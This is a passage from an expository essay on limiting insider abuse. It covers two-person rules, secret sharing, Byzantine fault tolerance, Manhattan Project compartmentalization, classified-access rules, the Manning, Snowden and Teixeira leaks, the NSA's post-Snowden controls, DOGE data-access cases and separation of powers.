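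Other results are mixed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people on the briber's side to agree. This made no difference when the bribery game was played once but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it.

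*Corrupt Collaboration* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) is the best-known study of dishonest pairs. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number to player B, who then rolled and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match 16.7 per cent of the time, but the 20 pairs in the main version, who played 20 rounds each, reported matches 81.5 per cent of the time. People who played both parts reported matches 54.9 per cent of the time. Half of the B players claimed a match in every round, including all five whose partner always reported a six.

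When Weisel and Shalvi paid B a flat €1 a round whatever the result, matches fell to about 42 per cent, so B still lied for A's benefit, but much less. This suggests that an employer should not let a checker profit from what they approve. The pattern held when the researchers repeated both versions in Britain. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2017) describes another experiment in which 89.7 per cent of participants lied when all members of a group had to report the same number to be paid. People who had been honest alone tended to lie in the group.

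These experiments test the four-eyes principle under unfavorable conditions because they leave out its main strength, the risk that a partner will report a corrupt proposal. Schikora's officials could veto a corrupt deal but could not report their partner, and nobody in the die-rolling game could be caught. This sets *r* to zero in the recruitment formula, so any plotter who keeps asking eventually finds a partner. The stakes were also small, and the participants, mostly students, did not risk losing a job or going to prison. The experiments do show that a second person can make dishonesty easier, by supplying an excuse or a better plan, when both gain from it and neither has anyone to report it to. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that corruption becomes more likely the longer two partners cooperate, which is one reason to rotate staff.

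### Losses from real frauds

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
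| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Nearly half of these frauds involved collusion. If dishonest pairs formed only by chance, at the rates in the arithmetic above, they would be a hundred times rarer than dishonest individuals. Part of the gap exists because controls stop many people who act alone, so groups make up a larger share of the frauds that succeed.

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses because people working together can get around more controls. But large sums may also be better guarded, so that only groups can reach them, and some groups may include senior managers, who steal more whether or not they collude. The figures can't show how many frauds separation of duties prevents, because a thief who gives up for lack of a partner leaves nothing to investigate.

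The figures do support the emphasis on reporting. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

### Sharing a secret

Any two of a Minuteman squadron's five crews can launch, so no single crew can block a valid order. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to set a similar threshold for recovering a secret, such as the code to a vault. He divided the secret into shares so that a chosen number of holders could recover it and any smaller number would learn nothing about it.

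Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line 7 + 3*x*. The three shares are the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

- 7 + 3 = 10
- 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

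Any two points determine a line, so the first two holders can combine their shares to find the secret. They subtract the first share from the second to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the share at *x* = 1 to get the value at *x* = 0, which is the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

The first holder alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 10, and a secret of 4 would mean a slope of 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the holder learns nothing about the secret from the share. Cutting a code in half is much weaker, because someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000.

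For a higher threshold, Shamir replaced the line with a curve that takes more points to determine. If any *k* of *n* people can recover the secret, *k* must collude to misuse it and *n* − *k* + 1 must refuse in order to block its use. With two of three, both numbers are two. But the scheme protects the secret only until someone uses it. Once two holders have combined their shares, both know it, and someone has to change it.

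### Traitors who tell different people different things

Shamir's scheme also assumes that holders hand over their real shares. If the second holder says 3 instead of 2, the first two will calculate a secret of 6, and the first holder can't tell that it is wrong. Adding the third holder's share shows that the three points do not lie on one line, but not who lied. With a fourth share, the three honest points would line up and show who lied.

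Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease found the same number in a more general problem, which they presented in 1982 as a story about Byzantine generals. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and some of the officers may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered. They can do this with *f* traitors among *n* officers only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

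With only three officers, one traitor can prevent the other two from acting together. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders, so he must attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant reasons in the same way and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

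With one commander and three lieutenants, the lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two true reports out of three. If the commander is the only traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three reports and make the same choice. Withstanding two traitors takes seven officers, and withstanding three takes ten.

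The result depends on traitors being able to tell different people different things and misquote what they heard. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge, a lieutenant can't misreport it, and a commander who signs contradictory orders reveals himself as a traitor. An open meeting has a similar effect. A committee of ten that works through private messages can withstand three traitors, but if its members meet in one room and vote aloud, everyone hears the same votes, and six loyal members who agree can carry a decision.

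## Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

Governments compartmentalize secrets under a need-to-know rule, which gives each person only the information their task requires and so limits what any one traitor can betray. They do this because a scientist can memorize a secret and give it away alone, with nothing missing afterwards, whereas a clerk who wants to steal from his employer may need a second signature.

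Suppose 1,000 people work on a secret project and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. The chance of at least one spy is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If everyone knows everything, that is also the chance of losing the whole secret. If the project is instead split into 20 teams of 50, each knowing a different twentieth of the secret, the chance of at least one spy is still 63 per cent. But each part has only about a 5 per cent chance of leaking (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and on average the enemy learns about one part in 20.

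This arithmetic assumes that all the parts are equally valuable and that nobody needs to see more than one. In a real project some parts are worth far more than others, and somebody has to fit them together.

### How Groves divided the work

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known attempt to apply need-to-know to a very large enterprise. Civilian officials had required strict compartmentalization in uranium research since 1940, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in September 1942, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and extended it from the laboratories to almost everything the project did.

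The project's rules gave people classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. Supervisors were to organize employees into small teams, where possible, and forbid them to inspect or discuss each other's work. No one was exempt because of rank, including members of Congress.

The distance between sites helped compartmentalize the work. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium used in bombs. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, the other bomb material, using methods that came largely from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

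Written agreements controlled what the sites could tell one another. In June 1943 Groves agreed on terms with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. The two laboratories could exchange only information that would help the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part in these exchanges and ruled out any discussion of production reactors, weapons or schedules. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person to discuss the most sensitive matters.

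Groves's staff broke up plant blueprints so that no reader could see much of the whole, told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Los Alamos bought its goods through an office in Los Angeles because an outsider might have inferred the nature and progress of the work from its purchases (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, *Manhattan District History*, 1961). Security officers also gave people and materials code names for use in letters, such as "A. H. Comas" for Compton and "94" for plutonium.

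At Los Alamos, badges showed who could go where. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes one colour for scientists, group leaders and other key people, and another for clerks, construction workers and less central technical staff. Each outlying test area had its own list of permitted visitors, with their names and badge numbers.

Most workers did not know what their plant was making. At one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Since the security staff could not explain why secrecy mattered, they had to appeal to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. Many workers learned what they had helped build only when the first bomb fell on Japan in August 1945.

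Need-to-know was meant to limit spies, but it also kept most of Congress from supervising the project's spending. According to the notes in *Documents from Restricted Data*, a collection of papers on the history of nuclear secrecy, the project's leaders feared Congress finding out more than they feared Germany finding out, because Congress could stop the project and Germany probably couldn't. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year. Officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who got the money through without telling their colleagues what it was for. Representative Albert Engel threatened to oppose the budget and air the rumours he had heard, but he backed down and eventually toured Oak Ridge with four other congressmen.

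### The exception at Los Alamos

Groves first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists whom Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, thought a military setting was unsuited to research, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. Groves agreed that the laboratory would start out under civilian management.

The scientists also opposed compartments inside the laboratory, and many had seen their effects in other war research. Need-to-know works well when a manager can say in advance which facts a task requires. Los Alamos needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to work together on problems that nobody could list beforehand. They had only about two years before usable amounts of bomb material would arrive.

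Groves wanted the laboratory subdivided in the usual military way. Under the compromise, Los Alamos in effect became one large compartment. Scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory but accepted harsher restrictions on contact with everyone outside it, which was one reason for choosing a remote mesa. The Army fenced the whole town and put a second fence, more than nine feet high with alarms and floodlights, around the technical area. Censors opened residents' mail, and for more than a year residents could leave the vicinity only in emergencies.

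Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy inside the laboratory, which kept the Army from controlling what scientists told one another. Under Oppenheimer's rules of June 1943, people could see a document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Group and division leaders, who understood the work, decided who could read what, and the library kept a list. Oppenheimer asked people to think before they spoke but did not regulate conversation.

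Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos, where scientists discussed the laboratory's problems. Groves complained that it revealed too much about the whole project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists and exclude technicians. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who attended regularly would have a nearly complete picture of the laboratory's progress, and say that this was the colloquium's purpose. Speakers avoided some topics of little scientific but great military value, or discussed them without figures. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules, although the bomb designers needed them.

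### What divided knowledge cost

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said scientists had not realized they could produce enough of the rare form of uranium for a bomb because the facts they needed to connect were in different compartments.

Nobody can test Szilard's figure, and he was among the system's bitterest opponents. The mistake he described was also made mainly before Groves took charge. American officials were already planning on a uranium bomb by the end of 1941, so if compartments caused this delay, civilian officials had imposed them.

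Other complaints concerned Groves's own system. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month, comparing compartmentalization to working with "three hands tied behind your back". Compton wanted more people exempted from it, and both Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller thought the links between Los Alamos and other sites were inadequate. A committee that reviewed the laboratory in 1943 found that its scientists had learned only by accident about a uranium compound that then looked promising as a bomb material.

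Groves argued that compartmentalization also made people more efficient by keeping them at their own tasks. But Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that soldiers with some technical training were running the laboratory's calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months. Feynman credited their new interest, which led them to invent better methods and work at night. This is one man's recollection of one small group, but it suggests that people may need to know more than their instructions to do a job well.

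Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing large quantities of uranium in water, unaware that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. Strict need-to-know rules also weaken the two-person rule, because a partner who does not know what a process is for may not recognize an accident or sabotage.

James Franck, a physicist who had worked in Chicago, said in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but that compartmentalization had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. Most of the scientists came to roughly the same view, though it leaves open whether the policy had kept the secrets.

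### Who got the secrets out

Groves needed compartments partly because he could not insist on strict screening. In July 1943 he cleared Oppenheimer, whom he thought loyal and "absolutely essential to the project", over the objections of security officers, who knew of Oppenheimer's past communist associations. According to Restricted Data: The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Groves later told his civilian successor that he had doubted the loyalty of some other people he employed.

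The project's official history records more than 1,500 investigations of leaks, according to Aftergood (2014). Most of the leaks came from carelessness, and investigators found about a hundred cases of espionage. They uncovered no German or Japanese spying. The serious spies worked for the Soviet Union, an American ally.

Soviet agents also infiltrated the compartmentalized sites. In 1943 investigators found that communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul. By April 1944 a Soviet engineer had obtained considerable technical information from employees of the Chicago laboratory. The National Counterintelligence Center nevertheless judges that the most useful information came from Los Alamos, where the three best-known spies worked.

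**Klaus Fuchs** was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in the 1930s and had passed secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1941. He came to New York in December 1943 with a group of British scientists, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. There he worked on the theory of one method of separating uranium and gave the Soviets his papers on it. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos to work on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium to set off a runaway chain reaction. He gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test.

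Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He worked on experiments that tested implosion, and as a scientist he was entitled to attend the colloquium. In late 1944, while on leave in New York, he sought out Soviet contacts and offered them what he knew. Neither he nor Fuchs knew the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

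David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, helped make moulds for the explosive charges around the plutonium. As a technician, he could not attend the colloquium. He testified in 1951 that he first learned what the laboratory was building from his wife, who had heard it from his brother-in-law, the Soviet agent Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass passed on sketches of the moulds and, after the war, a crude drawing of the bomb based largely on other people's talk. His account is weak evidence because he later admitted lying at the trial about his sister Ethel's part.

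### Did the least divided site leak the worst?

Fuchs's case is close to a controlled comparison, because the same spy worked first inside a narrow compartment and then in an open laboratory. By his own later account, he did not understand the importance of plutonium or the full scale of the American programme until he reached Los Alamos. Greenglass worked on the same bomb as Fuchs and Hall but with a technician's access, and he gave away much less than either. Both comparisons suggest that compartments limit the damage one person can do.

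The cases of Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall don't show that openness at Los Alamos caused the worst leaks. Los Alamos had the design of the bomb, so a spy there would probably have done great harm under any rules. Need-to-know rules can't keep a secret from a spy whose work requires it, and both men needed to know about implosion, Fuchs to calculate how it would behave and Hall to do his experiments. Stricter compartments would have hidden from them how other groups were solving the rest of the problem, but not the central idea.

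Compartmentalization is also weaker where a job requires access to several compartments. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, was a radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge, so he could enter buildings that most workers could not. His spying became widely known only in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death.

The openness of Los Alamos also had large benefits. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr visited from late 1943 and prompted experiments on basic questions about fission that the laboratory had neglected. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the flow of fluids, gave the laboratory much of its physical understanding of implosion. Fuchs was one of the British scientists, who eventually worked in nearly all of the laboratory's divisions. In the summer of 1944 the laboratory discovered that its simpler bomb design would not work with plutonium. It reorganized around implosion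 and tested the new bomb within a year, which would have been much harder if the physicists and explosives experts had needed permission to talk.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in August 1949. Many historians think espionage saved it a year or two, while others think its uranium supply set the pace, so knowing the design early made less difference. On either view, Los Alamos was probably right to trade some secrecy for speed in a wartime race to build the bomb. That trade would be worse for a laboratory with no deadline and many years of secrets to keep.

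### Clearance levels and categories

Congress carried the wartime controls into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes it as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. The Act also tightened screening by requiring the new Atomic Energy Commission to investigate a person's character, associations and loyalty, and to decide that giving them access to restricted data would "not endanger the common defense or security". In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves told a 1954 hearing that the Act left no room to consider a person's usefulness, however great, and that on that reading he would not clear Oppenheimer again.

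The American system now combines screening with compartments. Officials mark a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its disclosure could do. Investigators examine a person before the government grants a clearance up to one of these levels. Particularly sensitive documents also carry categories, often under code names, for subjects such as a weapon design or an intelligence source. A person may read a document only if they meet three conditions:

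1. Their clearance is at least as high as the document's level.
2. They have been admitted to every category marked on the document.
3. They need the document for their work.

An imaginary weapons laboratory has two categories, Design and Production. Everyone in the table needs all four documents for their work, so only the first two conditions matter.

| | Bomb drawing (Secret; Design) | Assembly plan (Secret; Design and Production) | Delivery schedule (Top Secret; Production) | Safety notice (Confidential; no category) |
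|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist (Secret; Design) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Assembly chief (Secret; Design and Production) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Planner (Top Secret; Production) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| General's aide (Top Secret; no category) | No | No | No | Yes |

An aide can have a higher clearance than a physicist and still be allowed to read less, because access also depends on the categories of information each person is approved for. Investigators give high clearances to people they judge trustworthy, and the categories limit how much anyone can betray if that judgment is wrong. Ten categories allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so officials can fit access closely to each job. However, they have to keep each person's list up to date as people change roles.

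These rules govern reading, but a reader can copy a secret into a document with a lower marking. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working on computer security for the US Air Force, put the reading rule into mathematical form and added a rule against writing to a lower level. For example, a program with access to Secret material may not write to a Confidential file, even if its user is cleared for both. This blocks a careless or malicious program, but not a person who memorizes the page.

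The third condition is the hardest to enforce. A guard or a computer can check a level or a category against a list, but somebody has to judge whether a person needs a particular document, and that has become harder as files have moved onto shared networks. Fuchs would have met all three conditions for the bomb drawing.

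## Need-to-know after 2001 and the Snowden leak

Need-to-know can also keep a fact from the person who would have understood its importance. The best-known complaint of this kind is in *How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have requested it, but none did. In other cases an agency sent information only to people inside a compartment, or refused a request for it.

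The commissioners argued that a need-to-know rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need a fact. The scientists at Los Alamos had made much the same objection. An analyst who doesn't know that a clue exists can't ask for it. The commissioners also thought officials had the wrong incentives, because officials risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much but weren't punished for sharing too little.

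The commissioners wanted to replace this culture with one of "need-to-share". Agencies would separate the information in each report from its secret source and send the most shareable version to as many people as possible. A reader who wanted more could query the network, which would grant or refuse access under set rules and record who had asked. Each agency would keep its own database, but other agencies could search it. These controls relied less on deciding beforehand who could see a report and more on recording who had looked, which protects secrets only if somebody reads the records.

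Compartments were not the only cause of the failure. The commissioners thought that "connecting the dots" described a symptom, and that the deeper problem was that nobody had been in charge of each case. Attorney General John Ashcroft claimed that Justice Department memoranda from 1995 explained why intelligence and police officials had not shared what they knew, but the commission's staff rejected this as an oversimplification, according to Aftergood. Need-to-share was the simpler lesson, though, and over the next few years agencies put far more of their reports on shared networks.

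### Manning and the shared network

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks roughly 700,000 documents from such a network, including about 250,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Her job was to study threats around her base near Baghdad, but the first cable she leaked came from the American embassy in Iceland.

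Manning's clearance covered everything on the military's Secret-level network. She didn't need most of it for her work, but nobody checked whether she needed a file when she opened it. She could copy reports by people she had never met about countries she had never worked on, whereas David Greenglass, the machinist who spied at Los Alamos, could betray only what he saw at his bench or heard from colleagues.

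A military court sentenced Chelsea Manning to 35 years in prison, and President Barack Obama commuted the sentence in 2017. The State Department took its cables off the military network in late 2010. In October 2011 Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats, people who misuse their legitimate access. Edward Snowden began copying NSA files in bulk nine months later.

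### Why an administrator stands outside the compartments

Snowden was a systems administrator. Administrators install and repair the software that checks users' clearances and categories, back up files, move them to new machines, and correct the access lists when people change jobs. They therefore maintain the controls that are supposed to restrict them, and an account that can do this work can usually also copy files its owner has no reason to read.

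An administrator needs to handle files but does not need to know what is in them, and simple access rules can't allow one without the other. Encryption can help, because an administrator can move an encrypted file without being able to read it, but whoever manages the encryption keys can still read the files. An agency can also apply separation of duties, with one administrator managing accounts, another making backups and a third keeping the logs.

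Snowden worked for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, where moving large numbers of files between servers was part of his job. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), his bulk copying set off no alarm because it resembled his ordinary work, and none of his methods required advanced computer skills. When a fellow administrator asked why he was storing an unusual amount of data, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. Jérôme Kerviel had satisfied the support staff at Société Générale in the same way.

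The committee found that Snowden used colleagues' credentials to get access his own privileges didn't give him. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers.

Screening had not caught Snowden either. A contractor reviewed his background in 2011 without speaking to his former supervisors at the CIA, who had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. The reviewers consulted only two character references, his mother and his girlfriend.

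### How much he took, and why

Estimates of how many documents Snowden took differ widely. Privacy SOS gave an early reported figure of 20,000. The House committee put it at more than 1.5 million, from two classified networks. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 documents, less than a tenth of one per cent of the committee's figure.

These figures count different things. An agency trying to limit the damage has reason to count every file Snowden might have removed, while newspapers count what they received or printed. The committee suspected that even Snowden did not know everything he had. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, but the intelligence agencies assessed only a small part of them, so even people with access to the secrets are uncertain of the true harm.

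General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said Snowden had betrayed his country, Rappler reported in 2013. The House committee largely agreed in a review its members adopted unanimously. It said most of the files concerned military and intelligence programmes that interested foreign governments and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden had said his breaking point was an official's testimony to Congress in March 2013, but he had begun copying files in bulk eight months earlier, a few weeks after managers reprimanded him over an email argument. The committee found no evidence that he ever raised concerns about surveillance with an oversight official. He left for Hong Kong and then Russia, which granted him asylum.

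His defenders point to what he revealed. The first story based on his documents showed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized this programme, and Congress ended it that year. Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials and that a contractor who used the official channels would have faced retaliation. The committee replied that the 1998 whistleblower law covered contractors. It conceded that the law did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, but thought a Defense Department regulation would have protected him.

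The committee's account also has weaknesses. Its staff did not interview Snowden, and they did not interview his co-workers directly. A critic in Common Dreams (2016) called the published summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest". Still, the phone-records programme explains only a small part of what he copied, so he may have exposed an unlawful programme and also taken a great deal of unrelated material.

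Need-to-know failed whether Snowden was a principled protester or a spy, because it has to stop both. If it had worked, it would also have kept the phone-records programme secret for longer.

### Two administrators instead of one

Alexander announced a "two-man rule", modelled on the practice for nuclear weapons, under which an administrator could access or move sensitive data only with another administrator present. The NSA also locked its server rooms and required people to enter in pairs. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, noted that the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix. He compared the change with the two-person control introduced after the case of John Walker, a Navy warrant officer who had sold encryption secrets to the Soviet Union.

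Alexander also planned to cut the number of administrators by 90 per cent, from about 1,000 to 100, and automate most of their work, according to ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*. If 1 administrator in 1,000 would leak, the rate assumed earlier for spies, this cut would lower the chance of at least one leaker from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, thought the best defence was to reduce the number of trusted people. He warned that two-person control can double staff costs.

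In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general checked seven of the NSA's 40 new measures. The National Security Archive has published the audit, with many passages blacked out.

| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators into tiers with different powers | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done |
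| Monitor privileged users with new technology | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to copy data to removable media | Not done; the number rose |

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people held special privileges. Its officials told the auditors they had kept the count by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. After the leak they withdrew privileges from some users, made them apply again and treated the new total as a reduction. Requiring two people to enter a server room together does little good if either can then work unwatched, and the auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, including data centres in Texas and Utah.

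NSA officials replied that they had acted fast because the danger was urgent and that nobody could eliminate the risk from insiders. They added that the need-to-share policy had changed how they had to run their systems. That policy did conflict with the new controls, but the conflict doesn't explain the missing records.

In 2018 the NSA's inspector general still listed two-person control of data centres as improperly implemented, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same failing a year later, and Burgess, a former CIA officer, reported it again in an article on a review from around 2021. All three may describe the same unfinished work, but it was still incomplete about eight years after Alexander announced it. By 2025 outside auditors judged that the agency's information security programme as a whole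 did not meet the government's definition of effective, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025).

The House committee thought that a few simple changes, including two-person control over copying to removable media, would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. Two-person control could plausibly have prevented or limited the copying, but it is less certain that a second person would have recognized his searches as wrong, since his colleagues had already accepted his explanations.

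### Teixeira

In April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had been posting classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to a small group on the chat service Discord. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Like Snowden, Teixeira worked in computer support. But he didn't need an administrator's powers, because his account let him read intelligence reports unrelated to maintaining the network. Two-person control over administrators would not have restricted that access. Air Force investigators found that staff on his night shift sometimes worked alone for hours and could print documents without anyone checking.

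They also found that his unit had invited support staff to intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. Similar explanations had helped Feynman's machine operators at Los Alamos work faster, but the Massachusetts briefings gave support staff secrets they did not need.

Supervisors caught Teixeira taking notes on classified reports and told him to stop looking into matters outside his job, but some of them decided not to tell security officials. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Insider-threat monitoring depends on people reporting such behavior as much as on software.

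### Access by order from above

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira each went beyond what their superiors had authorized, but the dispute in 2025 was over access that agency heads themselves granted. President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order that January, with the stated aim of modernizing the government's computers and cutting waste. Elon Musk led it at first. Agency heads soon gave DOGE staff access to databases that career officials had guarded closely.

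The US Treasury runs the government's payment systems, which hold Social Security numbers and home addresses. In February 2025, a federal judge in New York barred DOGE staff from these systems in a suit brought by 19 states. That spring, she let several of them in after they had received training and vetting. In a separate case, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and others claimed that the Treasury had opened its systems to untrained people and that career staff who protested lost their jobs. The government replied that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and no valid claim. In July 2026, a judge in Virginia refused to dismiss the case, according to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access*. He has not ruled on whether the access was lawful.

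Unions and retirees sued over DOGE's access to the Social Security Administration's records. In April 2025, a Maryland judge, Ellen Hollander, limited DOGE to anonymized data handled by trained and vetted staff. The Supreme Court suspended her order in June without explanation, with three justices dissenting, according to TRT World's *US Supreme Court allows DOGE to access broad Social Security data*.

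FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows* describes a January 2026 filing in which the government corrected what it had told the court. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and the agency could not tell what they had put there. One of them had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results. The agency maintained that its earlier statements about its safeguards were accurate and said no employee outside the DOGE team had known about the agreement.

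A federal appeals court nevertheless cancelled Hollander's order in April 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* (2026), the majority followed the Supreme Court and held that the plaintiffs had not shown they needed emergency relief. The judges called the government's admissions "alarming" but had to decide on the record from a year earlier. Neither court decided whether the access was lawful. Later that month Hollander allowed the unions to demand documents and testimony, according to Law&Crime's *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case*.

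**Personnel records.** One court has ruled on that question in a case about the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal employees. On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the office had broken the Privacy Act of 1974. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act*, the office had given 20 DOGE staff access to at least 14 systems, almost always with administrators' powers. The government said the staff needed this access for modernization. Cote found that officials had granted it largely in case the staff might need it later, contrary to the need-to-know principle. An internal investigation found no sign that anyone had copied the plaintiffs' data out of the office's systems.

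The agency's leaders set aside rules that would have prevented this, including one that limits each user to the access their work requires. They also temporarily removed some career database administrators' access while DOGE staff were receiving theirs, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*. The government argued that the case was over because it had withdrawn DOGE's access and adopted new procedures. Cote disagreed, writing that any safeguard "ultimately depends on the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce them". She has yet to decide on a remedy, and the workers want her to order the deletion of any data that DOGE extracted, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

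## Separation of powers

Judge Cote could rule against the officials in the personnel-records case because none of them could dismiss her or cut her pay. That independence comes from the separation of powers, which is meant to keep anyone who controls one branch of government from using all of the state's power.

### From Montesquieu to the parchment barrier

The French jurist Montesquieu gave the classic account in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He distinguished the powers of making laws, carrying them out, and judging crimes and disputes. A ruler who held the first two could make oppressive laws and enforce them oppressively. A judge who also made the laws would have arbitrary control over people's lives. Montesquieu concluded that power must check power. He took as his model England, where the executive could reject laws but not write them.

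American critics of the proposed Constitution quoted Montesquieu to object that it let the president veto laws and the Senate vote on appointments. Madison replied in *The Federalist 47*. According to the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*, he defined tyranny, as Montesquieu had, as the gathering of all powers "in the same hands". He also pointed out that England mixed its powers too. In his reading, Montesquieu objected only to one body holding the whole power of another.

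Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* (1788) that the powers would not stay separate unless they overlapped. Most of the American states had written down the limits of each department and trusted these "parchment barriers" to hold. Virginia's constitution declared its three departments separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had decided cases that belonged to the courts and was getting used to directing the governor. Nobody resisted, because the judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Jefferson did not think the number of legislators made this safer, since "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one".

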